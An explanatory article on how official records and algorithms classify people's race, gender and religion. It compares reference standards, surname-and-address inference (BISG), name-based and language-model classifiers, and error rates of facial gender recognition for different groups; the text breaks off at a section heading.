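# Contesting and correcting official and automated classifications of race, gender and religion

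## What it means for a recorded race, gender or religion to be wrong

Governments, hospitals, schools, employers and companies keep records that classify people by race, gender and religion. Census offices use these records to count groups, civil rights agencies search them for signs of discrimination, and border guards read the gender on a passport. Sometimes an entry contradicts what the person says about themselves. A man's health file may list him as female, a woman who gave up her parents' religion may still be registered as a believer, and most US statistics will count a family from Cairo as White. When people ask for a change, the record-keeper may honestly reply that the entry is accurate. Accuracy depends on what the entry is supposed to match, and an entry for race, gender or religion could be compared with several different things.

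No laboratory test can determine which race category a person belongs in. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the race categories for all US federal statistics. Its current standards (OMB, 2024) describe these categories as "socio-political constructs" and say they are not an attempt to define race biologically or genetically. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) explains that history and political power produced such categories and could have produced different ones, but that the categories still have real effects on the people placed in them.

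### How a label enters a record

The most direct way to record someone's race, gender or religion is self-identification, in which the person ticks a box or tells a clerk. An observer, such as a police officer or a nurse, may instead assign a label based on how the person looks, sounds or is named. This is an observer-assigned label. A record-keeper may also copy the label from another file or take it from a parent or housemate. A computer program may infer it from something correlated with it, such as a surname, an address or a face. This is called proxy inference, or imputation when analysts use it to fill gaps in data so that they can compare groups. For example, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) turns a surname and an address into probabilities of race, with error rates that differ between groups.

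The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies to collect race and ethnicity by self-report wherever possible. Otherwise it permits proxy reporting (a knowledgeable person answers), record matching and observer identification. It treats imputation separately, as a way of editing data after collection. Agencies that run statistical surveys must document which method they used. For administrative files they must do so only "whenever feasible", and in practice the method is often unknown. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared the scores that COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending, gave to Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. Their analysis became one of the most cited in research on biased algorithms, but one of the journalists told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had decided who was Black. The sociologist Pamela Oliver,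 who studied imprisonment in Wisconsin, told them that one person's race can change between records within a single jurisdiction.

Changing how people are classified can change what a column measures, even if its heading stays the same. Until the 1950s, US census interviewers generally decided a respondent's race. The 1960 census began asking people to identify their own race, after evidence of large undercounts of non-white residents and under pressure from the civil rights movement. Hanna and colleagues quote the demographer Matthew Snipp, who called this change a "fundamental redefinition of race".

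### Four standards for calling a label right or wrong

A reference standard is whatever one checks a label against. The four in common use are what the person says, how others perceive the person, what is written in documents, and the person's body and descent. Misclassification is a mismatch between the recorded label and the chosen standard. When the term is used without qualification, the standard is self-identification.

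Sami is an invented patient whose parents moved from Lebanon to Michigan before he was born. When he was a newborn, a hospital clerk glanced at him, asked his mother a few questions, and entered "White", "female" and "Muslim" in his new file. At thirty-five, Sami describes himself as Middle Eastern, a man, and not religious. He takes testosterone and has a beard, but he has never changed any of his documents.

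| Standard | "White" | "Female" | "Muslim" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | Wrong: he says Middle Eastern | Wrong: he says he is a man | Wrong: he says he has no religion |
| Others' perception | Wrong: strangers take him for an Arab | Wrong: strangers take him for a man | Right: strangers assume it from his name |
| Documents | Right: his school file says White | Right: his birth certificate says female | Right: his childhood enrolment form says Muslim |
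| Body and descent | Right under the federal definition of 1997, wrong under that of 2024 | Right by chromosomes, less clear by hormones | Right if religion passes from parent to child |

Sami's documents all support the hospital, but they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. His parents and a few clerks supplied all of them during his childhood, so they mostly repeat the same early judgement.

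Each standard can also be divided further. Hanna and colleagues, adapting a scheme by the sociologist Wendy Roth, distinguish the race a person gives in an open answer from the box they tick on a form with fixed options. Sami might write "Lebanese" but tick "White" because no other option fits better. They also distinguish the race others see at first glance, the race others infer after hearing an accent or a surname, and "reflected race", the race a person believes others see. They leave ancestry out of their table because many geneticists and sociologists object to equating race with genetic descent. But descent still has legal force in some places. Some Native American tribes, for example, require a minimum "blood quantum", a fraction of tribal ancestry, for membership.

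### Why the purpose of a record matters

A landlord who turns Sami away after a phone call is reacting to his name and voice, not to the box he would tick on a census form. How others perceive a person is therefore the better standard for studying discrimination. Hanna and colleagues recommend using first-glance appearance to study racial profiling, and race inferred from accent or surname to study discrimination in housing and at work. They recommend using the race a person ticks on a form to study population change, vital statistics and rates of disease, and the race a person gives in answer to an open question to study voting and political mobilisation. They warn that using the wrong measure may misrepresent or understate a racial disparity.

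Gender works in much the same way. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) distinguishes gender identity, perceived gender and bodily sex, and shows how a measure can suit one task and fail at another. Self-reported gender is a valid basis for calculating a wage gap, but a weaker one for testing whether online recruiters discriminate, because recruiters respond to the gender they perceive. Gender guessed from profile photographs can capture that bias but is the wrong basis for calculating the wage gap. Perceived gender can also change within a single job application: a recruiter may take a woman named Alex for a man when reading her CV and for a woman at the interview. Bodily sex matters in health care. A hospital that invites patients for cervical screening needs to know whether Sami has a cervix, which the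 word "man" does not show, and a single "gender" field cannot record both his gender and his anatomy.

Dong and Wang add that a label may be useful for measurement and still have no authority over the person it describes. They call a gender prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's capacity to determine their own gender, and conclude that every such prediction is illegitimate to some degree. Part of the harm is misgendering, which means treating or recording someone as a gender other than the one they identify with. They would allow imputation only where it helps counter discrimination in a way that analysts cannot achieve by other reasonable means. Unlike their argument about measurement, this one assumes that people have authority over their own gender, so someone who thinks a state may properly record bodily sex will not accept it.

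Besides respecting the respondent, self-identification is practical in a census because the person is available to ask and the answer does not vary with the interviewer. But a person's self-identification can change with circumstances, and Hanna and colleagues cite research linking it to arrest records and class position. Where a label gives access to something scarce, such as a reserved university place, pure self-declaration also leaves the institution unable to reject a false claim, which harms the people for whom it reserved the place. OMB avoids this problem by barring the use of its categories to decide who is eligible for a federal programme. Brazil addresses it through heteroidentification, in which a panel confirms or rejects a candidate's declared race by appearance.

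### The wrong box and the missing box

Sami was recorded as "White" either because the clerk chose the wrong category on a form that offered "Middle Eastern", or because the form offered nothing closer than "White". In the second case, the right category was missing, so a more careful clerk could not have avoided the error.

The 1997 federal standards in the United States had no separate category for people of Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) origin and included them in the definition of White. *Differences in health behaviors and health outcomes*, a study of Arab Americans in California, reports that the census recoded some people from "Other" to White when they indicated an origin in the region, so their recorded race differed from the one they had chosen.

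One result was that researchers studying the health of Arab Americans could not identify them in national data. Much of what is known comes from small studies in Michigan, around the Arab enclave in Dearborn. *The Effects of Ethnic Identity on Discrimination and Depression and Anxiety* reports that these studies point to high levels of discrimination and to worse mental health than among white residents of the state. Arab Americans who live in an enclave may well differ from those who live elsewhere, so the Michigan results may not hold nationally.

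In March 2024 OMB made MENA one of seven minimum categories, alongside American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Black or African American, Hispanic or Latino, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and White. It also merged the separate questions on race and Hispanic ethnicity into one, on which people may tick as many boxes as apply. Much of the evidence came from a 2015 Census Bureau trial that covered 1.2 million housing units and included about 75,000 re-interviews to learn how people preferred to identify.

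In the trial, people's answers depended partly on which boxes were offered. Without a MENA box, 90.8% of Armenian respondents chose White. With one, 79.0% chose White and 12.6% chose MENA. Only 8.0% of Sudanese respondents and no Somali respondents chose MENA, although several public commenters had asked OMB to place all three groups in that category. OMB left them out of the category's examples and called for more research. The existing boxes also worked poorly for many Hispanic or Latino people. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of those who identified as Hispanic or Latino, more than 23 million people, either reported no race or were classified under "Some Other Race" alone. The merged question addresses this, but some critics feared that it would hide Afro-Latinos. The trial found no significant drop in their number. In later interviews, however, about half of the Afro-Latino participants ticked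 only "Hispanic or Latino" on the merged question, although they had also ticked "Black" when they signed up.

In November 2026 the new Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) category was already in the rules, but Meguerditchian and colleagues (2026), in *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, note that government surveys still offered no MENA box and that the Census Bureau still counted people who gave such an origin as White. They estimate that the MENA population in 2024 was 3.1 million by stated ancestry alone, and 5.2 million when they also used clues such as birthplace, language and family relationships. The 2024 standards remain in effect, but OMB (2025) moved the final compliance deadline from March to September 2029, and OMB (2026) gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans, the second such extension.

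The 2030 census may not ask about race. A proposed rule published in September 2026, the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), would restrict demographic questions because, the Bureau argues, a count meant for sharing out seats in Congress should be "colorblind". The Bureau also expects a shorter form to raise response rates, according to *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026). It could still ask about race in other surveys or draw on existing government records, but it has not said whether records would replace people's own answers. Civil rights advocates object that using records this way would let the government, rather than the respondent, determine a person's race. MALDEF (2026), a Latino legal organisation, opposes both removing the questions and using tax and administrative records to fill in data.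 The choice between asking people and using records matters a good deal for people of MENA origin, since most existing records predate the new category and would still classify them as "White". The campaign group Hands Off Our Census (2026) counted 149,928 public comments on the proposal by the close on November 2. The Bureau must send its list of topics to Congress by April 1, 2027.

### Why a correction may not travel

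A source register is where an entry is first made, and a derived register is one that copies the entry. Sami's birth registration is a source. His passport record, which takes his gender from it, is derived, as is the file of an insurer that imported his details from the hospital.

Sami may get his birth registration changed and still have the old entry in his passport record, if the passport office copied it once and never checks for updates. If he goes to the passport office instead, the staff may say they can only repeat what the birth register contains, or they may make the change only for the next automatic update to reverse it. A Hungarian dispute over a gender entry has raised the question of who must act when the error is in a derived register. For race, there is often no single source, because hospitals, police forces and schools each record it separately. Hanna and colleagues point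 to health studies in which people's self-identification differed from their medical records and from their death certificates, which the people they describe cannot correct.

### Contesting, correcting and remedying

Contesting a label means disputing it through a complaint, an appeal or a lawsuit, and correcting it means changing the record. A remedy repairs the harm the label caused, for example by compensating the person or reopening a decision that relied on it.

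Any of these can happen without the others. Sami may contest "female" and lose because the body that hears his case uses chromosomes or documents as its standard. Rectification, the legal right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, has the same problem, since someone must still decide what "inaccurate" means. A classification can also be corrected without a complaint. Once agencies apply the 2024 standards, millions of people will be able to give an answer that the old forms did not offer. Before that, an individual complaint about "White" was unlikely to succeed because the clerk had no better category to offer. Sami's insurer refused to pay for his treatment because he was recorded as "female". If the hospital amends his file, that will not reverse the refusal, and he will have to challenge it separately.

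## Guessing race, gender and religion from names and addresses

Organisations often want to know the race, gender or religion of people they have never asked. Many US records omit race because of legal restrictions and privacy concerns, scientific journals print authors' names but not their genders, and India's electoral rolls leave out religion. Researchers, regulators and marketing companies fill such gaps by guessing from names and addresses, a method called proxy inference. People may never learn that they have been labelled, which makes the label hard to contest.

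### From a name to a label

Most programs that guess gender or race from a name start from a set of records that give both the name and the characteristic, such as the US government's records of baby names. The program looks up a name and finds what share of the people with that name belongs to each group. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) use the name Leslie as an example in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*. If 77% of the Leslies in the records are women, the program gives any new Leslie a 77% probability of being a woman. A cut-off then turns the probability into a label. Most gender programs set it at 50%, so they label every Leslie a woman and get 23 in every 100 wrong. A cut-off of 80% would leave every Leslie without a label, including the 77 in every 100 whom the 50% cut-off labels correctly.

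The 77% figure describes the list, and the Leslies in someone's data may be different. Van Buskirk, Clauset and Larremore (2023), in *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification*, merged 36 sources from more than 150 countries and predicted an error rate of 42% for Leslie. Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy. The share of women can also vary within one profession. According to Lockhart and colleagues, women make up 56% of the American Sociological Association but 83% of its section on sex and gender. A list that suited the whole association would probably undercount the women in that section.

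### Adding an address

Surnames are a poor guide to whether an American is Black or white, because the history of slavery left the two groups with many names in common. BISG therefore combines the surname with the place where a person lives. Health researchers developed it, and as *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) recounts, US regulators took it up to look for discrimination in lending, including in the case that led to the settlement with the car lender Ally. The formula is:

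P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) ÷ (the sum of that product over all races)

P(race | surname) is the share of people with a given surname who belong to a given race, taken from census tables. P(place | race) is the share of the country's people of that race who live in a given place. It is easy to confuse with P(race | place), the share of the place's residents who belong to that race.

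In an invented example, 50% of people with a certain surname are Black, 45% are white and 5% are of other races. One town is home to 0.04% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of every other group. Only the ratio between these shares affects the result, so the Black percentage is weighted by 4 and the others by 1. Multiplying gives 0.50 × 4 = 2.00 for Black, 0.45 for white and 0.05 for other, a total of 2.50. Dividing each number by that total gives a town resident with this surname an 80% probability of being Black, 18% of being white and 2% of being of another race.

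If the program then picks the likeliest race, it labels everyone in town with this surname Black. In every 100 of them, 18 white people and 2 people of other races get the wrong label. The same surname gives different results in other towns:

| Town's share of the Black population, compared with its share of other groups | Black | White | Other | Label for everyone | Wrong labels per 100 people |
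|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as large | 80% | 18% | 2% | Black | 20 |
| Equal | 50% | 45% | 5% | Black | 50 |
| A quarter as large | 20% | 72% | 8% | White | 28 |

In the last town, the 20 Black people in every 100 become white on paper because of where they live.

The formula multiplies its two pieces of evidence, which is valid only if surname gives no clue to address among people of the same race. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, point out how this assumption can fail. Americans of Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Vietnamese descent often have different surnames and live in different places, but the formula treats them all as Asian.

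The latest surname tables, released in April 2026, cover only the 156,620 surnames that occurred at least 100 times in the 2020 census, which leaves out about 10% of the population. For these people, standard BISG uses only the racial make-up of their neighbourhood. Dasanaike and Imai found that this affects 16 to 18% of Asian voters and 10 to 12% of Hispanic voters in Florida and North Carolina, compared with 6 to 11% of white voters. The tables also lack a Middle Eastern or North African category, so BISG cannot give Sami that label, whatever his surname.

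### How a cut-off changes the count

Suppose each of a town's 1,000 residents has a 30% probability of being Black, and these probabilities are accurate. Adding them up gives the correct count of 300 Black residents, but giving each resident the most likely label gives none. Labelling can therefore distort a count even when the probabilities are accurate. It usually undercounts smaller groups, because few of their members live where their group is the most likely guess.

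Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction*, measured this effect in a voter file that the US data company TargetSmart sells to campaigns and researchers. They compared the file's race labels with the race that 6.4 million North Carolina voters had stated when registering. The file labelled 28.2% fewer voters as Black than had reported being Black, a shortfall of more than 400,000 people, and 10.1% more as white than had reported being white. Of the 28.2 percentage points, 16.3 came from the company's probabilities being too low and 11.9 from converting those probabilities into labels. In 48 of the 50 states, the file labelled fewer people as voters of colour than the company's own probabilities implied.

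Analysts often try to reduce errors by labelling only people whose most likely race has a probability of at least 80%. In North Carolina, this raised accuracy among labelled voters from 84.4% to 92.8%, but it left 32.1% of voters without a label and worsened the undercount of Black voters.

Dong and colleagues propose choosing all the labels together, so that the totals match the sum of the probabilities. This cut the combined error in the groups' shares from 15.0 to 7.4 percentage points, while accuracy fell only slightly, to 84.1%. However, the method gives some people a label that the program rates as less likely for them, which may be acceptable in a statistic but is harder to defend to a person who objects to the label. With 100 Leslies and no other information, calling 77 of them women and a random 23 men would give the right totals, but about 35 labels would be expected to be wrong,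 compared with 23 if all were called women. Accuracy falls less in the voter file because it contains many borderline cases, whose labels can be changed with little increase in expected errors.

A researcher who needs only a group total can count each Leslie as 0.77 of a woman instead of assigning each one a gender. Dong and colleagues recommend this where possible, as does *ℓBISG* (2026), which adapts BISG to places without surname-by-race tables. This method does not help an organisation that must decide which individuals to write to.

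### Who gets the wrong label

Lockhart and colleagues measured how often such programs are wrong, and for whom, by comparing their output with people's own answers. They emailed every author with a listed email address who had recently published in a sociology, economics or communication journal. Of these nearly 140,000 people, 19,924 answered questions about their gender, race and background. The researchers then ran the names through four gender programs and four race programs.

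Genderize.io, the most popular of the gender programs, was wrong for 4.6% of the scholars, and 3.5 times as often for women as for men. Among Chinese women the error rate was 43%, against 13% among Chinese men. It was wrong for every non-binary scholar, because it can return only "male" or "female". The error rate among transgender scholars was 57%, and 92% of the transgender people with a wrong label were non-binary. Among transgender men, the error rate was 8%. The differences between groups persisted even when the researchers counted only guesses that a program rated at least 99% certain.

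The race programs did worse, even though the scoring was lenient and counted a guess as correct if any of the program's labels matched any label the person had chosen. Their accuracy ranged from 47% to 86%. The most accurate one was wrong less than 10% of the time for white, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese scholars. It was wrong between 55% and 80% of the time for scholars who were Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern or North African, or who described their race as "other". Its overall error rate was as low as 14% mainly because about 70% of the scholars were white.

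Only 14% of those contacted replied, and social scientists who publish in English are an unusual population, so the overall rates would not hold for a bank's customers. Lockhart and colleagues expect the rates for particular groups, such as Chinese women, to apply better to other populations, though even these can vary within a group. Parents' education affected the race programs' error rate in opposite directions for Black and Indian scholars, so no single correction for class would work for both.

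### Surnames taken at marriage

A woman who takes her husband's surname also takes on its racial associations. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, measured the effect in six southern US states where more than 38 million voters had stated their race. A version of BISG that also uses first names correctly classified 55.2% of Asian women and 64.8% of Asian men, and 79.0% of Hispanic women and 85.8% of Hispanic men. It was slightly more accurate for Black women than for Black men.

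North Carolina's old voter files show the surnames that women had before changing them, which allowed a direct test. Among Hispanic women who shared the surname of a partner of another race, the program was right for 10.9% when it used the current surname and for 50.6% when it used the earlier one. For Asian women the figures were 13.5% and 40.1%. Among women whose partner was of their own race, using the earlier surname was no more accurate, which suggests that the married name causes much of the error. But it explains only part of the gap between men and women. Among Asian voters, leaving out women with the surname of a partner of another race narrowed the gap from 9.6 to 4.9 percentage points.

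These errors can distort research even when analysts use the probabilities instead of assigning labels. The usual method for estimating group differences from BISG assumes that, among people of the same race in the same place, surname is unrelated to the outcome under study. But women who marry outside their race and take their husband's name differ politically from other women of their race, so the errors do not cancel out. Dasanaike found that these errors nearly doubled the estimated gap between Asian men and women in party preference. In a national study of turnout, they had the opposite effect, and correcting for married names more than tripled the estimated gender gap among Asian voters.

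Many southern women keep their maiden name as a middle name, so analysts can sometimes recover it. Otherwise, analysts can ignore the married surname and rely on first name and place. This improves many group estimates but makes individual guesses worse for most married women, because their husbands are of the same race.

### Language models as classifiers

Large language models can guess a person's race without a surname table, because their training texts mention many people by name alongside their ethnicity or religion. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, gave models a voter's full name and county and asked for one racial category. For each group of Florida voters, the table compares the share labelled correctly by Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with the share labelled correctly by a version of BISG that also uses first and middle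 names.

| Self-reported race | Gemini 3.0 Flash | BISG with first and middle names |
|---|---|---|
| White | 88.4% | 91.5% |
| Black | 81.7% | 67.0% |
| Hispanic | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Asian | 72.8% | 60.4% |
| All four groups | 83.8% | 78.0% |

The sample contained equal numbers from each group, so the bottom row doesn't estimate accuracy among all Florida voters. The gain is mostly among Black and Asian voters. Gemini was almost as accurate without the county, at 82.8%, so it relied mostly on the names. It was probably not just recalling published voter files, since language models kept their advantage in two states that never post theirs online.

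Other models did less well. Dasanaike compared 35 in four states. Thirty beat standard BISG in every state, but at their lowest reasoning settings only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat the version with first and middle names in all four. Newer models were not reliably better than older ones, and more reasoning sometimes reduced accuracy. With high reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini labelled 91% of a balanced sample white and was right for only 33% of voters, compared with 73% when reasoning was off.

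Language models also rely less on the neighbourhood. An earlier version of the research, *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026), found that BISG mislabelled about 40% of Black voters in North Carolina's poorest neighbourhoods and over 65% in its richest. Few Black people live in most rich neighbourhoods, so the errors follow the same pattern as in the last town of the invented example. The later paper found that using language models nearly halved the link between neighbourhood income and error for Black voters in three states, but did not weaken it for Hispanic voters.

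Statistics based on better labels were still unreliable. Dasanaike trained a small classifier on labels from a language model and used the classifier's probabilities to calculate margins of error for estimated racial gaps. The margins contained the true gap in only five of twelve cases for turnout and income, and in none of six for party registration.

### Religion

How well a name reveals religion depends on how distinct the names of different religious communities are. In India, Muslim names are unusually easy to tell from others. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2023), in *It's All in the Name*, trained programs on a 2006 survey of more than 115,000 rural households that had stated their religion. The programs read names letter by letter, so they can handle unfamiliar names and variant spellings. The letters F, Q and Z suggest a Muslim name, because their sounds come from Arabic and do not exist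 in Sanskrit, while P and V suggest a non-Muslim one. For a second test, two people sorted 20,000 household heads in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, by name alone and agreed in 99.91% of cases. When the researchers classified 1,000 survey names by hand, they matched the stated religion 99.2% of the time.

An older program looks up each part of a name in a dictionary. In a test on names from Uttar Pradesh, it correctly identified 96% of Muslims and 99% of non-Muslims, excluding the 5% of names it could not classify. Most of the Muslims in the test were pilgrims to Mecca, who may have more recognisably Muslim names than average. Because non-Muslims are a large majority, mislabelling 1% of them would make about one "Muslim" label in twenty wrong.

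These figures concern only the distinction between Muslims and non-Muslims. "Non-Muslim" covers Hindus, Sikhs, Jains and Buddhists, whose names share linguistic roots and are harder to tell apart. In some states, people's names have a village, a father's name or a clan where names in other states have a family name. *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (2026), a study of Indian politics that also infers religion from names, therefore uses language models to find the surname first.

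Lebanon is a harder test, because its voter file divides people into many sects. Dasanaike drew 500 voters from each of the seven largest, and Gemini 3.0 Flash named the right sect for 66.5% of them, compared with about 14% for random guessing. It was right for 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters, whose names are distinctive, but for only 34.2% of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other Christians. Addresses can also mislead. Lebanese women keep their family name when they marry, but the state registers them in their husband's locality, so marriage introduces errors through the place, not through the surname as in the United States.

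Estimated population totals can be accurate even when many individual guesses are wrong, because errors in opposite directions, such as a Hindu labelled Muslim and a Muslim labelled Hindu, cancel out. When Dasanaike used Gemini to estimate India's religious make-up from its voter roll, the shares differed from the census by an average of 0.3 percentage points, but this is weak evidence of how many individuals were labelled correctly. The earlier version classified only 500 to 1,000 names per country, so its estimate for a group such as India's Buddhists, 0.7% of the population, depends on a handful of people.

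The Lebanese test checks each guess against the register, not what voters say about their religion. A name usually reflects the community of the parents who chose it, and most people keep their names when they convert or stop believing. A program would therefore probably label Sami a Muslim, as would a clerk guessing from his name.

### Which errors better data can reduce

Errors that come from gaps in the reference data are the easiest to reduce. For surnames missing from the census tables, Dasanaike and Imai trained a program to estimate race from spelling, using similar names that the tables cover. This improved on standard BISG, and a version that uses the whole name did better still, especially for Hispanic and Asian voters. Recovering maiden names corrects some of the errors caused by surnames changed at marriage, and a name list drawn from the population being classified would help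 in guessing gender from names such as Andrea.

More records cannot separate people who have the same name. Data on a million Leslies would make the 77% estimate more precise, but a program that uses only the name would still be wrong about 23 in every 100. Van Buskirk and colleagues conclude that gender programs are already close to this limit. On three sets of researchers, their own program agreed with the recorded gender about 96% of the time overall, 99% for common names with a strong gender association and 70% for names that are weakly gendered everywhere. Adding a guess at each person's country of origin did not consistently help. For names on none of their 36 lists, a commercial service did about as well as guessing "male" every time.

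Databases sometimes discard information that would help classify a name. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of the Chinese names 张伟 (masculine) and 张薇 (feminine). English-language journals print both as "Zhang Wei", so no program that works from the printed name can tell them apart. Keeping the original characters would help in such cases, unlike compiling a larger list of names in the Latin alphabet.

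Other errors come from a missing category. Adding a non-binary option to a program that guesses gender from names would make a correct answer possible for non-binary people, but a name rarely indicates that someone is non-binary. Some people also choose an androgynous name or publish under initials so that readers cannot tell their gender.

Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) warn in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* that dropping ambiguous names changes who is left in the data, because such names are more common in some groups than in others. They also argue that nobody can know the error rate of the guesses in a new population without comparing them with what people say about themselves. An organisation that infers race or gender to avoid asking would therefore still have to ask a sample of the people on its list to measure its error rate.

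## Guessing gender and race from faces

Software can also guess gender or race from a photograph alone. Automatic gender recognition software labels a person's gender from their face, voice or body, and most research on it uses faces. A shop or website can use it on people who have given no information about themselves.

### Recognising a person and classifying one

Face recognition is used to establish who someone is, usually by estimating whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Classification puts a face into a category, such as "female" or "Asian", that the program's makers chose in advance. Whether two photographs show the same person does not depend on anyone's view of gender or race, but a category label is right or wrong only by some reference standard. If a border gate matches Sami's face to his passport photograph, it has recognised him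 correctly, even if other software would label the same face female.

A program can be poor at matching faces but good at guessing gender. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (2025) found that general models that read images and text did far worse than dedicated programs at matching faces. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the features that such models extract from a face, and most of these classifiers reproduced a dataset's gender labels with about 99.9% accuracy.

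Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, describes a proposal by engineers to guess gender before searching for a face, so that the search has fewer photographs to go through. If the guess were wrong, the search would skip the right person. Transition can also make recognition harder. Scheuerman and Brubaker (2021), in *Gender Recognition Technology*, mention a set of trans people's faces that researchers collected from YouTube to try to identify the same person across a transition.

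### How automatic gender recognition works

Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness Through Feedback*, divide the process into four steps. First, the program finds the face and crops the picture around it. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, found that face detectors were less accurate for people who use "he" than for people who use "she". One detector did worse partly because it had trouble with bald heads.

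Next, the program normalises the image by resizing and aligning the face, evening out contrast and brightness, and removing the neck and background. Normalising cannot restore detail the camera never captured, and Buolamwini and Gebru point out in *Gender Shades* (2018) that default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin.

The third step is to extract features, meaning measurements that might help tell one category from another. Many programs measure the positions of landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. Others analyse the texture of the whole face. It is often unclear which features matter most. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) cites an experiment in which the eyes, cheeks and lips best predicted gender, while hair length did not. Since people put make-up on their eyes and lips, the software may partly be detecting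 make-up. Quaresmini and Zanotti cite other research in which hairstyle was crucial, even in systems designed to analyse only the face. A program that uses hair or make-up relies on local customs about how men and women should look, and may fail where the customs differ or where someone ignores them.

Finally, a classifier turns the features into a label. It learned to do this from labelled photographs, so it reproduces whatever standard the labellers used. Keyes quotes researchers who found a photograph tagged as female among their program's errors and wrote that they suspected it was "a man in a wig". They did not consider that the person might be a trans woman.

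Most commercial gender classifiers have had only two possible answers, "male" and "female", with probabilities that add up to 100%, so evidence against one automatically counts as evidence for the other. Scheuerman and colleagues found that Clarifai, an American company, gave a photograph of a young woman standing next to a statue a score of 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. A developer who used only the label would see "feminine", with no sign that the scores were almost equal. Buolamwini and Gebru criticised three other services for setting the cut-off themselves and not letting customers change it.

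Sami's beard would probably lead such a program to label him male, which is how he identifies. The program might well have labelled him female in a photograph from before he took testosterone, even if he already knew he was a man.

### The founding tests

In 2015 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested gender classifiers from five companies and one university on nearly a million photographs from visas and police files. The classifiers were 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points less accurate for women than for men, according to Buolamwini and Gebru. NIST used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean.

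Buolamwini and Gebru wanted to know how well such software worked for women with dark skin. Existing test sets were little help. In one, which the US government had designed to be geographically diverse, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women, so a program could mislabel a third of them and lose only about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy. The researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into "lighter" and "darker". In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

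| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The often-quoted error rates of 34.7% and 0.8% are IBM's for darker-skinned women and Face++'s for lighter-skinned men. IBM's error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.3%, so the gap within its own service was slightly larger.

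Poorer photographs from the African parliaments could have caused some of these errors, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were of consistent quality and the members had a wide range of skin types. The pattern remained. Microsoft's system mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. They did not conclude that skin colour alone was responsible. Darker skin may go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training photographs.

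The reference standard in this test was perceived gender. The researchers labelled the politicians from their names, their titles and the photographs themselves, so the test could not show how often the services contradicted people's own account of their gender. Scheuerman and colleagues tested that with 2,450 public Instagram photographs whose owners had added a gender hashtag. There were 350 photographs for each of seven hashtags, and the researchers kept only clear pictures of a single face. This table gives the share that each service labelled correctly, taking the hashtag as the standard:

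| Service | Woman | Man | Trans woman | Trans man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4% | 95.4% | 90.6% | 61.7% |
| Clarifai | 95.1% | 98.3% | 77.4% | 76.0% |
| IBM | 98.6% | 97.4% | 94.3% | 71.4% |
| Microsoft | 100.0% | 99.4% | 87.1% | 72.8% |
| Average | 98.3% | 97.6% | 87.3% | 70.5% |

The other three hashtags were "nonbinary", "genderqueer" and "agender". The researchers set the accuracy for these at zero because no service could return a correct answer.

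Trans men had the worst results in every service, and the researchers suggest that the training photographs of men showed a narrower range of appearances than those of women. Their evidence is indirect because the companies did not disclose their training data. The hashtags are also an imperfect standard, since some people who wrote "man" may be trans and some who wrote "trans woman" may also be non-binary. Trans people who use such hashtags may also look different, on average, from those who do not, so the 70.5% figure is not an estimate for trans men in general.

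Names may be a better guide than faces to the gender of trans men, because a trans man can choose a masculine name. Genderize.io was wrong about only 8% of the trans men in Lockhart and colleagues' survey of scholars, though these were different people from the Instagram users.

Keyes collected 58 papers, published between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading pattern recognition venues, that either developed automatic gender recognition or used it to test a more general method. Of these, 55 (94.8%) treated gender as having exactly two categories, 42 (72.4%) as unchangeable, and 35 (60.3%) as a matter of visible physical features. These counts include papers that made the assumption only implicitly, so they depend partly on judgement, and many of the remaining papers did not discuss the point. Keyes also read 12 papers that used gender recognition software to study people, mostly on social networks.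 None mentioned trans people or any limitation in how the software defined gender.

### What has changed since 2019

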